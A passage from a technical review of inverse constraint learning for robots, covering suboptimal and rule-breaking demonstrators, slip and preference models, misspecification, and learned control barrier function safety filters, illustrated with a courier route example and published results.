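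Equipment can also cause detours. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people whose control interface restricts them, so their demonstrations move towards the goal inefficiently. Its method rewards progress towards the goal and estimates where that reward can be trusted, which lets the robot look for faster solutions than the ones it was shown. A constraint learner given such recordings, whether in simulation or on hardware, could instead mistake the limits of a joystick for rules the robot must follow.

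These flaws matter most to methods that treat any trajectory better than the demonstrated one as a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove their inference rule only for a globally optimal demonstrator. If the courier has overlooked a permitted side street that saves a minute on route B, an imagined trip along that street will outscore the real one, and the learner will mark the street as forbidden. Chou and colleagues' tolerance δ protects against this by ignoring small improvements, but it also discards the evidence for any real constraint that makes the demonstrator's trajectory only slightly worse.

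Gaurav and colleagues expect their soft-constraint method to learn a different constraint from a suboptimal demonstrator, one that makes the demonstrations optimal. They didn't test this hypothesis. It fits the courier's case, since a ban on A would make even a pointless habit of taking B look optimal.

### One forbidden trip

Suppose the yard is in fact closed, and the courier cuts through it on one of the ten trips. Under a hard constraint, that one trip makes the joint likelihood of all ten zero. No finite amount of support for the ban can offset this, including the 18.1 nats the other nine trips would have provided.

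A low β allows for a courier who chooses badly among the permitted routes, but the model still gives every forbidden route zero probability. McPherson and colleagues' chance constraint allows for accidental violations, such as a van skidding into the yard, but not for a driver who turns into it on purpose.

Neural methods are less brittle because their scores never quite reach zero. Subramanian and colleagues describe such a score as an estimate of the probability that a trajectory is allowed. In ICRL, training stops changing the scores when the policy uses each route as often as the courier does. If the score for B is 1 and the courier uses A on one trip in ten, the score for A settles at about 0.015. The violation affects the score, but A still looks forbidden.

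The score rises as the courier violates the constraint more often. It settles at 0.03 if the courier uses A on 20 per cent of trips, 0.14 at 50 per cent, and 0.54 at 80 per cent. In the last case, a learner with a cutoff of 0.5 would mark the yard as allowed. These figures depend on A being worth 2 points more than B. If A's advantage were smaller, fewer violations would be enough for the learner to mark the yard as allowed.

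### Random errors and the wrong beta

Random errors can make a learner miss a real constraint, but they also make it less likely to infer a false one. Suppose the yard is closed, but on one trip in five the courier is distracted and picks any of the three routes at random. In ten trips there is then a 50 per cent chance that at least one goes through the yard, in which case a hard-constraint learner drops the real ban. The errors also send the courier along the ring road more often, so the chance that C goes unused, and could therefore be falsely banned, falls from 28 to 17 per cent.

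In continuous motion, random errors can move the inferred boundary either way. If the true limit is 3 and the demonstrator aims for it but stops at 2.8, a learner with only that recording forbids some positions that are allowed. With many recordings, the inferred limit is usually too far out, because a learner that treats the limit as hard must place it at or beyond the furthest recorded stop. If the stops are normally distributed around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the furthest of ten is at 3.15 on average and the furthest of a hundred is at 3.25, so more data makes the inferred limit less safe.

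The learner can also be wrong about how careless the demonstrator is. The survey by Liu and colleagues recommends the entropy term partly because it can represent bounded rationality and suboptimal behaviour, but someone still has to choose its weight. The table shows how the assumed value of β affects the interpretation of the ten trips along B. The last column uses a 10 per cent prior probability that C is forbidden.

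| Assumed β | Support for forbidding A, per trip | Further support for forbidding C, per trip | Probability that C is forbidden after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 nats | 0.47 nats | 93% |
| 1 | 2.02 nats | 0.13 nats | 28% |
| 4 | 8.00 nats | 0.0003 nats | 10% |

If the courier's true β is 1, a learner that assumes 0.25 misjudges both routes. It gives too little weight to the good evidence about the yard. It also infers with near certainty that the ring road is banned, though the records barely support this, because it predicts C for 38 per cent of the trips that avoid A.

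Assuming too high a β causes a different error. Suppose nothing is forbidden and the courier is careless, with a true β of 0.25. There is a 12 per cent chance that the first three trips all avoid the yard. If they do, a learner that assumes β is 1 would treat them as evidence for a ban at odds of 423 to 1, when the correct odds are about 8 to 1.

With a hard constraint, more data eventually corrects the false bans from either mistake, because an open route the courier sometimes uses will appear in the records. The choice of β therefore matters most when demonstrations are few or the permitted routes are rarely worth using.

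### Experiments with corrupted demonstrations

Liu and colleagues tested four inference methods on their five simulated robot tasks, using demonstrations that sometimes broke the constraint. They made the demonstrators take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained at least one violation. As that share rose, the trained policies broke the constraint significantly more often and collected less reward. The GAIL variant and the binary classifier degraded most. ICRL was the most robust, but its performance dropped significantly at 80 per cent.

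The courier's scores suggest why ICRL might keep working until most trajectories contain violations, but the comparison is rough. A robot's trajectory counts as corrupted whether one step in a thousand violates the constraint or all of them do, so if 80 per cent of trajectories are corrupted, the share of steps that violate the constraint could be much smaller. Random actions also make the robots clumsier in permitted places, so the experiment mixes violations with ordinary bad performance, and the published training curves don't show how much damage each did.

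The researchers judged each inferred constraint by the behaviour of a policy trained under it. They note that this training may fail to satisfy even a correct constraint, so some violations may come from the training rather than the inference. In a separate test on 7-by-7 grids, where they could draw the inferred constraints, most of the constraint sets were larger than the true ones even though the demonstrations were clean. A corruption test that counted spurious constraints would need to subtract the number inferred from clean demonstrations.

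*AWLS* (2026) tests imitation learning from noisy demonstrations on four simulated robot manipulation tasks from the DexArt collection. Adding noise that persisted from one action to the next reduced the demonstrator's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 20 per cent. Robot policies were then trained on mixtures of noisy and clean recordings. Every method did worse as the noisy share increased, but AWLS kept a higher success rate than the alternatives, apparently by favouring behaviour that earned more reward. Behaviour cloning copied good and bad demonstrations alike.

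Giving extra weight to high-reward demonstrations would be dangerous in constraint inference. The courier's trip through the yard earns a higher reward than any lawful trip, so the learner would give the most weight to the violation. It would discount the low-reward detours, which are the evidence for the constraint.

### Allowing for slips

Liu and colleagues suggest modelling demonstrators who follow a constraint only with a certain probability. The simplest version is a *slip model*. With probability ε (epsilon) the courier forgets the rules and chooses as if nothing were forbidden, and otherwise obeys the constraint set C:

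P(ξ) = (1 − ε) · P_C(ξ) + ε · P₀(ξ)

P_C and P₀ are the maximum-entropy distributions with and without the constraint. If ε is 5 per cent and A is forbidden, the courier takes A on 4.3 per cent of trips, B on 84.3 per cent and C on 11.4 per cent. Each trip along B gives 1.97 nats of evidence for the ban, slightly less than before, and each trip along A now gives 3.00 nats of evidence against the ban instead of ruling it out.

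| Trips through the yard, out of ten | Support for a ban if it is never broken | Support for a ban with 5% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 nats | 19.7 nats |
| 1 | ruled out | 14.7 nats |
| 2 | ruled out | 9.8 nats |
| 3 | ruled out | 4.8 nats |
| 4 | ruled out | −0.2 nats |

The remaining trips are all along B. The exact slip rate, ε, matters little when there is one violation. The support is 13.5 nats if ε is 1 per cent, 15.0 if it is 10 per cent and 14.8 if it is 20 per cent.

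But the user has to cap the slip rate ε, or give it a prior that favours small values, rather than let the learner fit it freely. With ε at 1, the courier always ignores the ban, so the model is the same as one with no constraint. If ε can take any value, a model with the ban can therefore never fit worse than one without it, however often the courier drives through the yard.

Another model fits almost equally well. A courier who is free to use the yard but loses 5 points for each crossing would take A on 4.2 per cent of trips, compared with 4.3 per cent for the courier who slips. For nine trips along B and one along A, the log-likelihoods of the two models differ by only 0.02 nats. Their predictions diverge when crossing the yard saves more time. During the earlier example's roadworks, which add 8 minutes to both B and C, the courier who slips would still take A on only 5 per cent of trips,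 while the courier who loses points would take it on 99 per cent.

In long recordings, applying the slip rate to each step is better than applying it to the whole trajectory. Otherwise, if a robot crosses a boundary once in a thousand steps, the learner treats the entire run as a lapse and loses the evidence from the other 999 steps.

### Ranking the demonstrations

A person who knows that the trip through the yard was wrong can tell the learner so. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have the user sort demonstrations into groups from best to worst. The learner then assumes that every trajectory in a better group is preferable to every trajectory in a worse one, so a few groups produce many comparisons. A violation placed in a worse group is strong evidence for the constraint, whereas the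 same violation treated as a good demonstration would have led the learner to rule the constraint out.

The method assumes that the ordinary reward is known and looks for an extra penalty on each feature of the environment, together with a yes-or-no variable for whether that feature is a constraint. For a trajectory i in a better group and j in a worse one, the model gives the user's preference the probability

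P(i preferred to j) = exp(β · r̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(β · r̄ᵢ − m) + exp(β · r̄ⱼ))

Here r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step, including the penalties, and m is a margin for that pair of groups. The larger the margin, the larger the difference in reward must be for the preference to be likely under the model.

Margins supply the distances that a ranking leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can cross grey, orange or red cells. Grey is fine, orange is bad and red is slightly worse. Knowing only the order, the learner could conclude that orange is halfway between the other two. The user also specifies that the gap between grey and orange is about twice the gap between orange and red, and the margins are tuned until the learned rewards reflect this.

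Suppose the courier's manager ranks the nine trips along B above the one along A. Every minute subtracts one point, so the average reward per minute is −1 on both routes before any penalty. If crossing the yard has a penalty of w, the average for A falls to −1 − w/4, because the trip takes four minutes. With β at 1 and no margin, a penalty of 12 gives the manager's preference a probability of 95 per cent. With a margin of 1, the penalty has to be 16 for the same probability.

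The averaging keeps long trajectories from dominating, but in the courier's case it also hides that A is faster. It dilutes brief violations too. One forbidden step with a penalty of 100 changes the average of a 100-step run by the same amount as one with a penalty of 10 changes the average of a 10-step run.

To find the penalties, the learner repeatedly changes one of them, or switches one constraint on or off, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on how well the result fits the rankings. It doesn't need to train a policy each time, so it needs much less computation than ICRL. Papadimitriou and Brown tested it on a simulated point that moves past two obstacles with penalties of 10 and 100, a robot arm, HalfCheetah and Ant, and report that it found more accurate constraints than existing methods did. However, it needs extra human input, because people have to provide examples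 of bad behaviour, recognise them as bad, and judge how much worse they are.

### Treating only the demonstrations as labelled

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier from examples known to belong to one class and unlabelled examples that could belong to either class. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) applies it to constraint inference. It treats the demonstrations as known examples of allowed behaviour and the current policy's trajectories as unlabelled, since they pass through both allowed and forbidden states.

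The distinction matters because a simpler classifier would treat everything the policy does as forbidden. If the policy makes 100 trips without a constraint, about 12 follow route B. With the courier's ten trips, B would score 10/(10 + 12), or 0.45, so the learner would mark the courier's own route as more likely forbidden than allowed. A two-step method first picks out the unlabelled examples that are probably forbidden, typically because they look unlike the demonstrations, and then trains the classifier on those and the demonstrations.

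*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) adds a store of trajectories from earlier policies. Once the policy has learned to avoid the yard, new data contains no trips through it, and without the stored trajectories the network may stop classifying the yard as forbidden. In three simulated robot tasks, the method recovered nonlinear constraints more accurately than a baseline and led to fewer violations.

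Positive-unlabelled learning can reduce the number of spurious constraints, but it doesn't protect against a demonstrator who breaks the rules. It treats every demonstrated state as certainly allowed, so one trip through the yard would label the yard as allowed. It also can't distinguish routes the courier avoids out of habit from routes that are forbidden, because a permitted route the courier never uses remains unlabelled and may look quite unlike the demonstrations.

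### Separating different demonstrators

An apparent violation may be lawful because the constraint doesn't apply to that demonstrator. If one courier has a permit to enter a yard and another doesn't, a hard-constraint learner given both couriers' trips will infer that everyone may enter the yard.

In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) infer a separate constraint for each type of demonstrator from trajectories not labeled by demonstrator. A neural network estimates how often each type visits each state-action pair, and the learner assigns every trajectory to the type under which it is most probable. It then infers a constraint from each group and trains a policy for each type, repeating these steps until the policies reproduce the demonstrations. An added training term keeps the policies for different types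 distinct.

In the robot tests, one type of robot had to stay out of a region behind the origin, and the other had to stay out of a region in front of it. The table gives the violation rate for each type across 100 runs.

| Task | ICRL, with one constraint for both types | A separate constraint for each type |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100%; 50% | 0%; 0% |
| Ant | 0%; 67% | 0%; 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%; 100% | 55%; 28% |
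| Walker | 100%; 100% | 31%; 25% |

The improvement is large, although a single constraint could hardly have suited two types with opposite limits. The researchers also assigned 20 per cent of the trajectories to the wrong type in the first round of training, and this had little effect on final performance. This shows that the learner can recover from its own early mistakes. The demonstrations themselves still contained no violations, because the method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the rules that apply to them.

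This assumption is risky when the same person sometimes obeys a rule and sometimes breaks it. If one courier is barred from the yard but uses it on one trip in ten, the learner could divide the trips between two types of courier, one barred and one with a permit, and mistake the violations for permitted trips. A record of who made each trip would prevent this. Separating the types also requires them to behave differently, and the user has to decide how many there are.

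### What a wrong model of behaviour can do

Every method here depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's aims produce the recorded actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how errors in that assumption affect the inferred reward. They argue that no simple model of human behaviour will be exactly right, and note that human demonstrations differ measurably from those the standard models generate. Tests with computer-generated demonstrators may therefore make inference look easier than it is.

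In their framework, f is the learner's model of the demonstrator and g is the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Both map a reward to behaviour. If the true reward is R, the learner sees g(R) and, given unlimited data, finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model is robust to the difference between f and g if R′ is always equivalent to R. "Equivalent" can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

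They prove that, as long as the model would give an equivalent reward when correct, it is robust to a different g exactly when

g = f ∘ t

for some change of reward t that always produces an equivalent reward. In other words, the demonstrator must behave just as the model predicts for a slightly different but equivalent reward.

A wrong β passes this test. If the courier's β is 0.25 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers rewards of −1, −1.5 and −2 for the three routes instead of −4, −6 and −8, up to a constant added to all three. These are a quarter of the true values but rank the routes correctly, so an agent that maximises them will still choose the best one. Habit fails the test, because a courier who takes B on 98 per cent of trips and each of the others on 1 per cent will seem to value B most, even if A is faster and permitted.

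The theory covers reward functions in finite decision processes without constraints, and its results don't carry over directly to constraint inference. With the reward fixed, the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by shrinking the rewards, so assuming a β of 1 when the true value is 0.25 would make it overstate the evidence for a ban on the yard. The theory also assumes that the learner's model can produce the observed behaviour. With β and the rewards fixed, bans on the three routes can produce only seven distributions, one for each non-empty set of permitted routes, and almost any real courier's behaviour would differ from all seven.

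*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how close the inferred reward stays to the true one, including when the observed policy is slightly perturbed or the model's parameters are wrong. It too is about rewards. A small perturbation can overturn an inferred hard constraint, because any use of the yard, however rare, rules out a ban. An inferred penalty changes more gradually. It is 4.2 points if the courier chooses A over B once in ten trips, 6.6 if once in a hundred and 8.9 if once in a thousand. If the courier never chooses A, the penalty has no upper limit.

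Skalse and Abate mention the problem of a learner that misjudges which options the demonstrator had, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021. The courier who doesn't know about the yard is a similar case. When the learner is inferring rewards, the missing option distorts the demonstrator's apparent preferences. A learner that infers constraints can't distinguish an option the demonstrator didn't know about from one that was forbidden.

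### Signs in the recordings

Some of these flaws leave traces that an analyst can look for before trusting the constraint.

**Habit** makes behaviour too regular. If the yard is closed and β is 1, the courier should still use the ring road on 12 per cent of trips, so thirty trips in a row along B would be surprising. A change in conditions is a better test of habit. If a delay on the street makes B two minutes slower than C, a courier who is weighing the permitted routes will take C on 88 per cent of trips, while one driving out of habit will stay on B.

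Excess caution varies between people and occasions, while a constraint such as a wall stays fixed. To detect it, an analyst can therefore infer the constraint separately from each demonstration and compare the boundaries, as the seven drives with the model car made possible. With methods based on optimality conditions, a large remaining error is another warning. When Zhang and colleagues misplaced Ant's limit, an analyst who didn't know the true limit could still have seen that the demonstrations fit poorly.

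**A violation** shows up as rare use of a very attractive option. If the yard were open and β were 1, the chance of the courier using it at most once in ten trips would be about one in nine million. Removing one trip at a time can also help reveal a violation. If one trip rules out the ban but the remaining trips support it by 18.1 nats, someone should find out what happened on that trip. The courier may have made a mistake, had permission, or accepted a penalty for crossing. Crossings that become common whenever they save a lot of time suggest a penalty rather than a ban.

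Random errors should make some trips slower and others faster. A distracted courier will sometimes enter the yard, but will also miss turnings and enter dead ends. If all the unusual trips are faster than the usual one, distraction probably doesn't explain them.

The demonstrator's choices between options known to be allowed can reveal a wrong β. If a courier takes B on 88 trips and C on 12, the ratio gives a β of ln(88/12) / 2, or about 1, regardless of the rule about the yard. This works only if the recordings include some trips along C. Otherwise, either a careful courier or a closed ring road could explain the data.

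**A mixture of demonstrators** produces clusters of apparent violations. If the trips through the yard all come from one courier, that courier probably has different permissions, and if they all fall on weekdays, the rule probably depends on the day. Violations by a single careless courier are more likely to be scattered.

**Ignorance** can't be detected from the courier's trips alone, because the courier would make the same trips whether a route was unknown or forbidden. It may become visible if the courier discovers the yard and then uses it nearly every day. Instead of waiting for that, an analyst can show the courier the map and record a few more trips.

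## Turning the inferred constraint into a safety filter

Suppose an automated van takes over the courier's round, and the learner has correctly inferred that the yard is closed. The simplest filter would block the van's next action if it would take the van into the yard. But if the van approaches the gate at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the filter predicts its position a tenth of a second ahead, the filter first intervenes one metre from the gate. Even if the van then brakes at 5 m/s², it enters the yard at 9.5 m/s.

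A list of forbidden states describes where harm happens. A filter has to act before the van reaches one of those states, while it can still stop, and how much earlier depends on its speed and brakes.

### Failure sets, reachable tubes and barriers

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those with the van inside the yard. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every state from which the van can no longer avoid them. A van with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs v² / (2a) metres to stop. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s² that is 10 metres, so a van 8 metres from the gate is still on a public street but already in the tube. At 5 m/s the van needs only 2.5 metres to stop, so at the same spot it is outside the tube.

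When wind or a slippery surface makes the outcome uncertain, engineers define the tube against the worst disturbance within stated limits. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the standard way to compute it. For each state, it computes how far the best control can keep the system from the failure set under the worst disturbance. The tube is the set of states where this signed distance is negative. The usual solvers work on a grid, which limits them to small systems. With 200 divisions per dimension, a three-dimensional state needs 8 million grid points and a six-dimensional one needs 64 trillion.

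Inverse safety filtering used a *control barrier function* B, which is non-negative on a safe set, in a form that checks one step at a time. There is also a continuous-time form. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller applies action u, the system stays in the safe set as long as the action satisfies

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, and the simplest choice is a positive constant times B. The condition lets B fall quickly when B is large but doesn't let it fall once it reaches zero. B is a valid barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

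For the van, a suitable choice is B = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the gate and the maximum deceleration is 5 m/s². With α(B) equal to B per second, the condition limits the acceleration to u ≤ 5 · (B/v − 1). The table shows this limit at 10 m/s and what the filter does if the controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Distance to the gate | B | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Acceleration after filtering (m/s²) |
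|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |

In general, the filter chooses the action by solving

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² over the available actions u, subject to the barrier condition

where u_ref is the action that the task controller proposes. This is a *quadratic program*, because the objective is a squared distance and the condition is linear in u. Computers can solve small ones quickly enough to run the filter at every control step.

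Distance to the gate would work as a barrier function only for a robot that can stop instantly. It would not work for the van, because the distance shrinks at the van's current speed, v, however hard the van starts to brake at that moment. At 5 metres and 10 m/s, no action satisfies the condition.

### What the learner recovers

Building a filter therefore requires knowing whether an inferred constraint describes the failure set or the tube. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that under ideal conditions it describes the tube.

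They start with a lemma that the same policies are optimal for two demonstrators who maximise the same objective, where one must never enter the failure set and the other must never enter the tube. A policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also never fails. The two demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies, and no one can tell from a recording which of the two sets a demonstrator was trying to avoid.

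The lemma assumes that failure follows whenever a demonstration enters the tube. A recording that stops 3 metres before the gate, with the van still moving at 10 m/s, contains a state in the tube but no failure. If the tube is defined for worst-case disturbances, a demonstrator who meets only mild ones could also pass through part of it without failing.

The theorem describes a learner that begins with no constraint and trains a policy to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. The demonstrator maximises the same total while obeying the hidden constraint. The learner then trains a classifier to distinguish the states its policy visits from those the demonstrator visits. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

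ĉ(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. The entropy bonus makes the unconstrained policy visit every state, and makes the demonstrator visit every state outside the tube. The demonstrator never visits a state inside the tube, so the score there is infinite. It is finite everywhere else, and the learner has recovered the tube exactly after a single round.

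The same calculation works for the three routes. Without a constraint, the policy takes routes A, B and C on 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent of trips. A courier barred from the yard takes them on 0, 88 and 12 per cent. Route A gets an infinite score, while B and C both score −2.02, so this learner correctly allows the ring road.

That answer requires the courier's true frequencies. None of the ten recorded trips is on C, so with those records C would get an infinite score too. Full coverage is therefore a very demanding condition. In continuous motion, the demonstrator has to visit every safe region right up to the edge of the tube. A safe place that no one can reach without crossing the tube will never appear in the data. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee from one task, and note that several tasks with the same dynamics and constraint can together provide it.

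The theorem also assumes exact optimisation and a classifier that can represent any function. A real network can't output infinity, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and the filter may then label safe states as unsafe if the demonstrator seldom visits them.

A simulation tests how much of this holds without these ideal conditions. In it, a car must drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. Its basic forward speed is 0.6, and a disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by only 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, just faster than the strongest combined push of about 0.85, while the other can reverse at only 0.1. The agile car's tube is therefore close to the obstacle itself, and the less agile car's tube is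 noticeably larger.

For each car, the learner had demonstrations covering about 200 start-goal combinations. Qadri and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the regions the learner marked as forbidden resemble the tubes they had computed on a grid. They also plot accuracy, precision and recall over three random seeds. According to the caption, however, these scores compare the learned region with the true failure set, so they don't test the claim about the tube. The main evidence for that claim is therefore the visual comparison. They attribute the errors to gaps in coverage, since they had to train a policy for every task, which made it hard to add more.

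The distinction between the tube and the failure set may have attracted little notice because earlier studies commonly used agile systems. These systems can turn or stop almost at once, so the two sets nearly coincide.

### When the brakes change

Changing the vehicle changes the tube but not the failure set. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20. A perfect learner would infer from the first car's demonstrations that being closer than 10 metres at that speed is forbidden. If a filter on the second car brakes only at 10 metres, that car passes the gate at 7.1 m/s. A boundary learned from the second car makes the first stop 10 metres short of the gate, which is safe but needlessly cautious.

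Qadri and colleagues train a new policy for the less agile car, using the learned region as a failure set. A policy that plans ahead would begin braking at 20 metres, in time to stay out of that region, so they don't describe the transfer as unsafe. The transfer is dangerous when a filter intervenes only at the learned boundary.

They agree that a boundary learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one overcautious. They also say that a boundary learned from a moderately agile system would make a less agile one avoid states where it could have stayed safe. This seems wrong under their own assumption that less agile systems have larger tubes. The less agile system is bound to fail once it is inside the moderately agile system's tube, so avoiding that tube doesn't rule out any states where it could have stayed safe. In the braking example, the weaker car needs 20 metres whether it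 is avoiding the gate or the stronger car's tube.

One remedy is to recover the failure set and then compute a new tube for each vehicle. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them mark as forbidden. For the two cars travelling at 10 m/s, the boundary would still be 10 metres before the gate, because the overlap can't be smaller than the more agile car's tube. Slow approaches would help more, since at 1 m/s the cars need only 0.1 and 0.2 metres to stop, so their demonstrations would locate the gate almost exactly. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics.

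A single vehicle's dynamics can change too. Liu and colleagues note that the safe gap between cars depends on their relative speeds, the traffic and the weather, so a fixed minimum distance learned from recordings can be too short to be safe or longer than necessary. A fixed rule of "stay 10 metres from the gate" is right for the van with good brakes at 10 m/s on a dry road. But the van needs only 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, and it needs 20 metres at 10 m/s if rain halves its braking.

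In *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), Xu and Liu account for this kind of change when inferring the constraint. They show that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. During training, an opponent disturbs the system to simulate errors in the dynamics model. The learner trains a policy that works despite the opponent, then adjusts the constraint until the policy matches the demonstrations.

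Liu and colleagues report that the method outperformed its competitors on simulated robots with random, partly random and adversarial noise, and that it handles changes in the transitions but not in the reward. A robust policy also protects only against disturbances up to the opponent's assumed strength. For example, if the opponent is assumed to be able to reduce the van's braking to 2.5 m/s², the policy leaves 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, but the van needs 25 metres if its real brakes manage only 2 m/s².

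A policy trained on the wrong dynamics can satisfy a correct constraint in training and easily violate it in the real environment, as Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. They therefore require the policy to satisfy the constraint under a range of possible models, a safeguard separate from making the inference robust.

### Training a barrier from the inferred constraint

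Recovering the tube is an advantage if the dynamics stay the same. Learning a barrier function requires examples of states where the system can remain safe and states where it can't, and the tube separates the two. If we labelled states using the failure set alone, we would label the van safe at 5 metres and 10 m/s, even though no barrier function can satisfy its condition there.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai use this result to train a neural barrier function, which they call an ICL-CBF. They start with demonstrations, the system's dynamics, and a *reference controller* that does the task without regard for safety. For the courier, this controller would simply drive the fastest route. Each round of training has four steps:

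1. Run the reference controller from random starting states, and use the current constraint network to label the states it visits. A state with a score of at least δ is unsafe.
2. Train the barrier network to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition on steps from one safe state to another.
3. Run the reference controller again, this time with a filter based on the barrier.
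4. Train the constraint network to output −1 on the demonstrator's states and +1 on the states from the filtered runs, and return to step 1.

The loop works like ICRL's but uses a filtered reference controller instead of a trained policy. The last round ends after the barrier training in step 2.

The demonstrator doesn't need to use a filter or a barrier function. But Yang and Sibai expect the inferred constraint to be overly conservative if the demonstrator departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety.

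Retraining the barrier in every round is slow, so in most of the experiments it was trained only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the filter tried a grid of possible actions, ruled out those that led to a forbidden state one time step later, and picked the remaining action closest to the reference action.

They tested the method on four simulated systems:

- a robot on a plane that can move in any direction and stop instantly, with a circular obstacle (150 demonstrations);
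- an inverted pendulum that must stay within limits on its angle and speed;
- a car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer, with a square obstacle (100 demonstrations);
- a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state that must not hit the ground (60 demonstrations).

One baseline, ROCBF, treats the outer edge of the region covered by the demonstrations as unsafe. Another, iDBF, treats a state as unsafe if it results from an action the demonstrator was unlikely to take. The researchers also trained a barrier on the true safety labels, to show what the same approach could do with a perfect constraint. The table gives the percentage of runs that collided, then the percentage that reached the goal. For the pendulum, a collision means leaving the permitted limits.

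| System | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a plane | 0; 9.8 | 0; 80.6 | 0; 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0; 95.0 | 0.2; 99.8 | 0.6; 99.4 |
| Steered car | 69.3; 6.4 | 1.8; 97.6 | 0.3; 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0; 0 | 17.1; 77.2 | 1.5; 98.0 |

The ICL-CBF was clearly better than ROCBF and also did better than iDBF, which had collisions in 2.8 per cent of pendulum runs and 65.7 per cent of quadrotor runs. On the first three systems, the ICL-CBF came fairly close to the barrier trained on true labels.

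The quadrotor result matters most for larger machines, and it is much less reassuring. With the learned filter, the quadrotor crashed in about one run in six, compared with one in 67 with true labels. Part of the gap comes from the shortcut. Retraining the barrier in every round cut collisions to 9.3 per cent and raised successes to 87.6 per cent, but took about a quarter more training time. Even then, the collision rate was six times as high as with true labels, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from errors in the inferred constraint.

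Another filter for the quadrotor used no barrier and checked each candidate action against the learned constraint one step ahead. The quadrotor crashed on 32.1 per cent of runs with a coarse grid of actions and 24.2 per cent with a finer grid. With the finer grid, the filter took about seven times as long to compute as the barrier version. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a barrier is useful even when the learned constraint is already meant to be a tube.

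The tests favoured the method in one respect, because all the demonstrations came from filters wrapped around the same reference controllers that the learner used. Every departure from those controllers therefore had a safety reason, whereas people seldom match a reference controller that closely. Even with this advantage, the constraint network for the robot on a plane marked areas far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the middle.

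### Choosing δ

Yang and Sibai found the results highly sensitive to δ, the score at which a state counts as unsafe. A lower δ makes the filter stricter by marking more states as unsafe, while a higher one may miss part of the tube. They used 0.6 for the robot on a plane and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum.

With this training loss, an ideal network gives a state the score (p − q) / (p + q) if the state appears p times in the filtered runs and q times in the demonstrations. With a cutoff of 0.6, a state counts as unsafe if the filtered runs visit it at least four times as often as the demonstrator does. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 1.9.

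These are raw counts, so the score depends on how many states the learner simulates. If it has twice as many simulated states as demonstrated ones, a state that makes up the same share of both sets scores 0.33. That is above the pendulum's cutoff, so a value of δ that works for one data set may not work for another.

The researchers suggest trying values of δ between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. They could count collisions in their simulations because they knew the failure set. Someone inferring an unknown constraint can't count violations of it, and choosing the δ with the most successful runs would tend to favour a filter that permits too much.

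### The guarantee that learning removes

If B is an exact barrier function, a theorem guarantees that the filtered system stays forever in the set where B is non-negative, provided it starts there and the controller changes smoothly enough and always satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem also requires B to have a non-zero gradient everywhere on the set's boundary.

A learned barrier may violate the condition at some states, because training checks it only at sampled ones. If the van never exceeded 8 m/s in the training runs, the barrier is untested at 10 m/s. At that speed, the quadratic program may have no solution within the limits of the brakes, or the filter may accept an action that leads into the tube. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that neural barriers scale better than exact methods but lack their correctness guarantees.

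Some researchers are trying to restore the guarantee by verifying a network during or after training. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) cites one such method, SEEV, which exactly verifies barrier functions built from ReLU networks. Verification can show that a barrier keeps a system with known dynamics inside a given set, but if the learner has wrongly inferred that the yard is open, even a verified filter will let the van drive into it.

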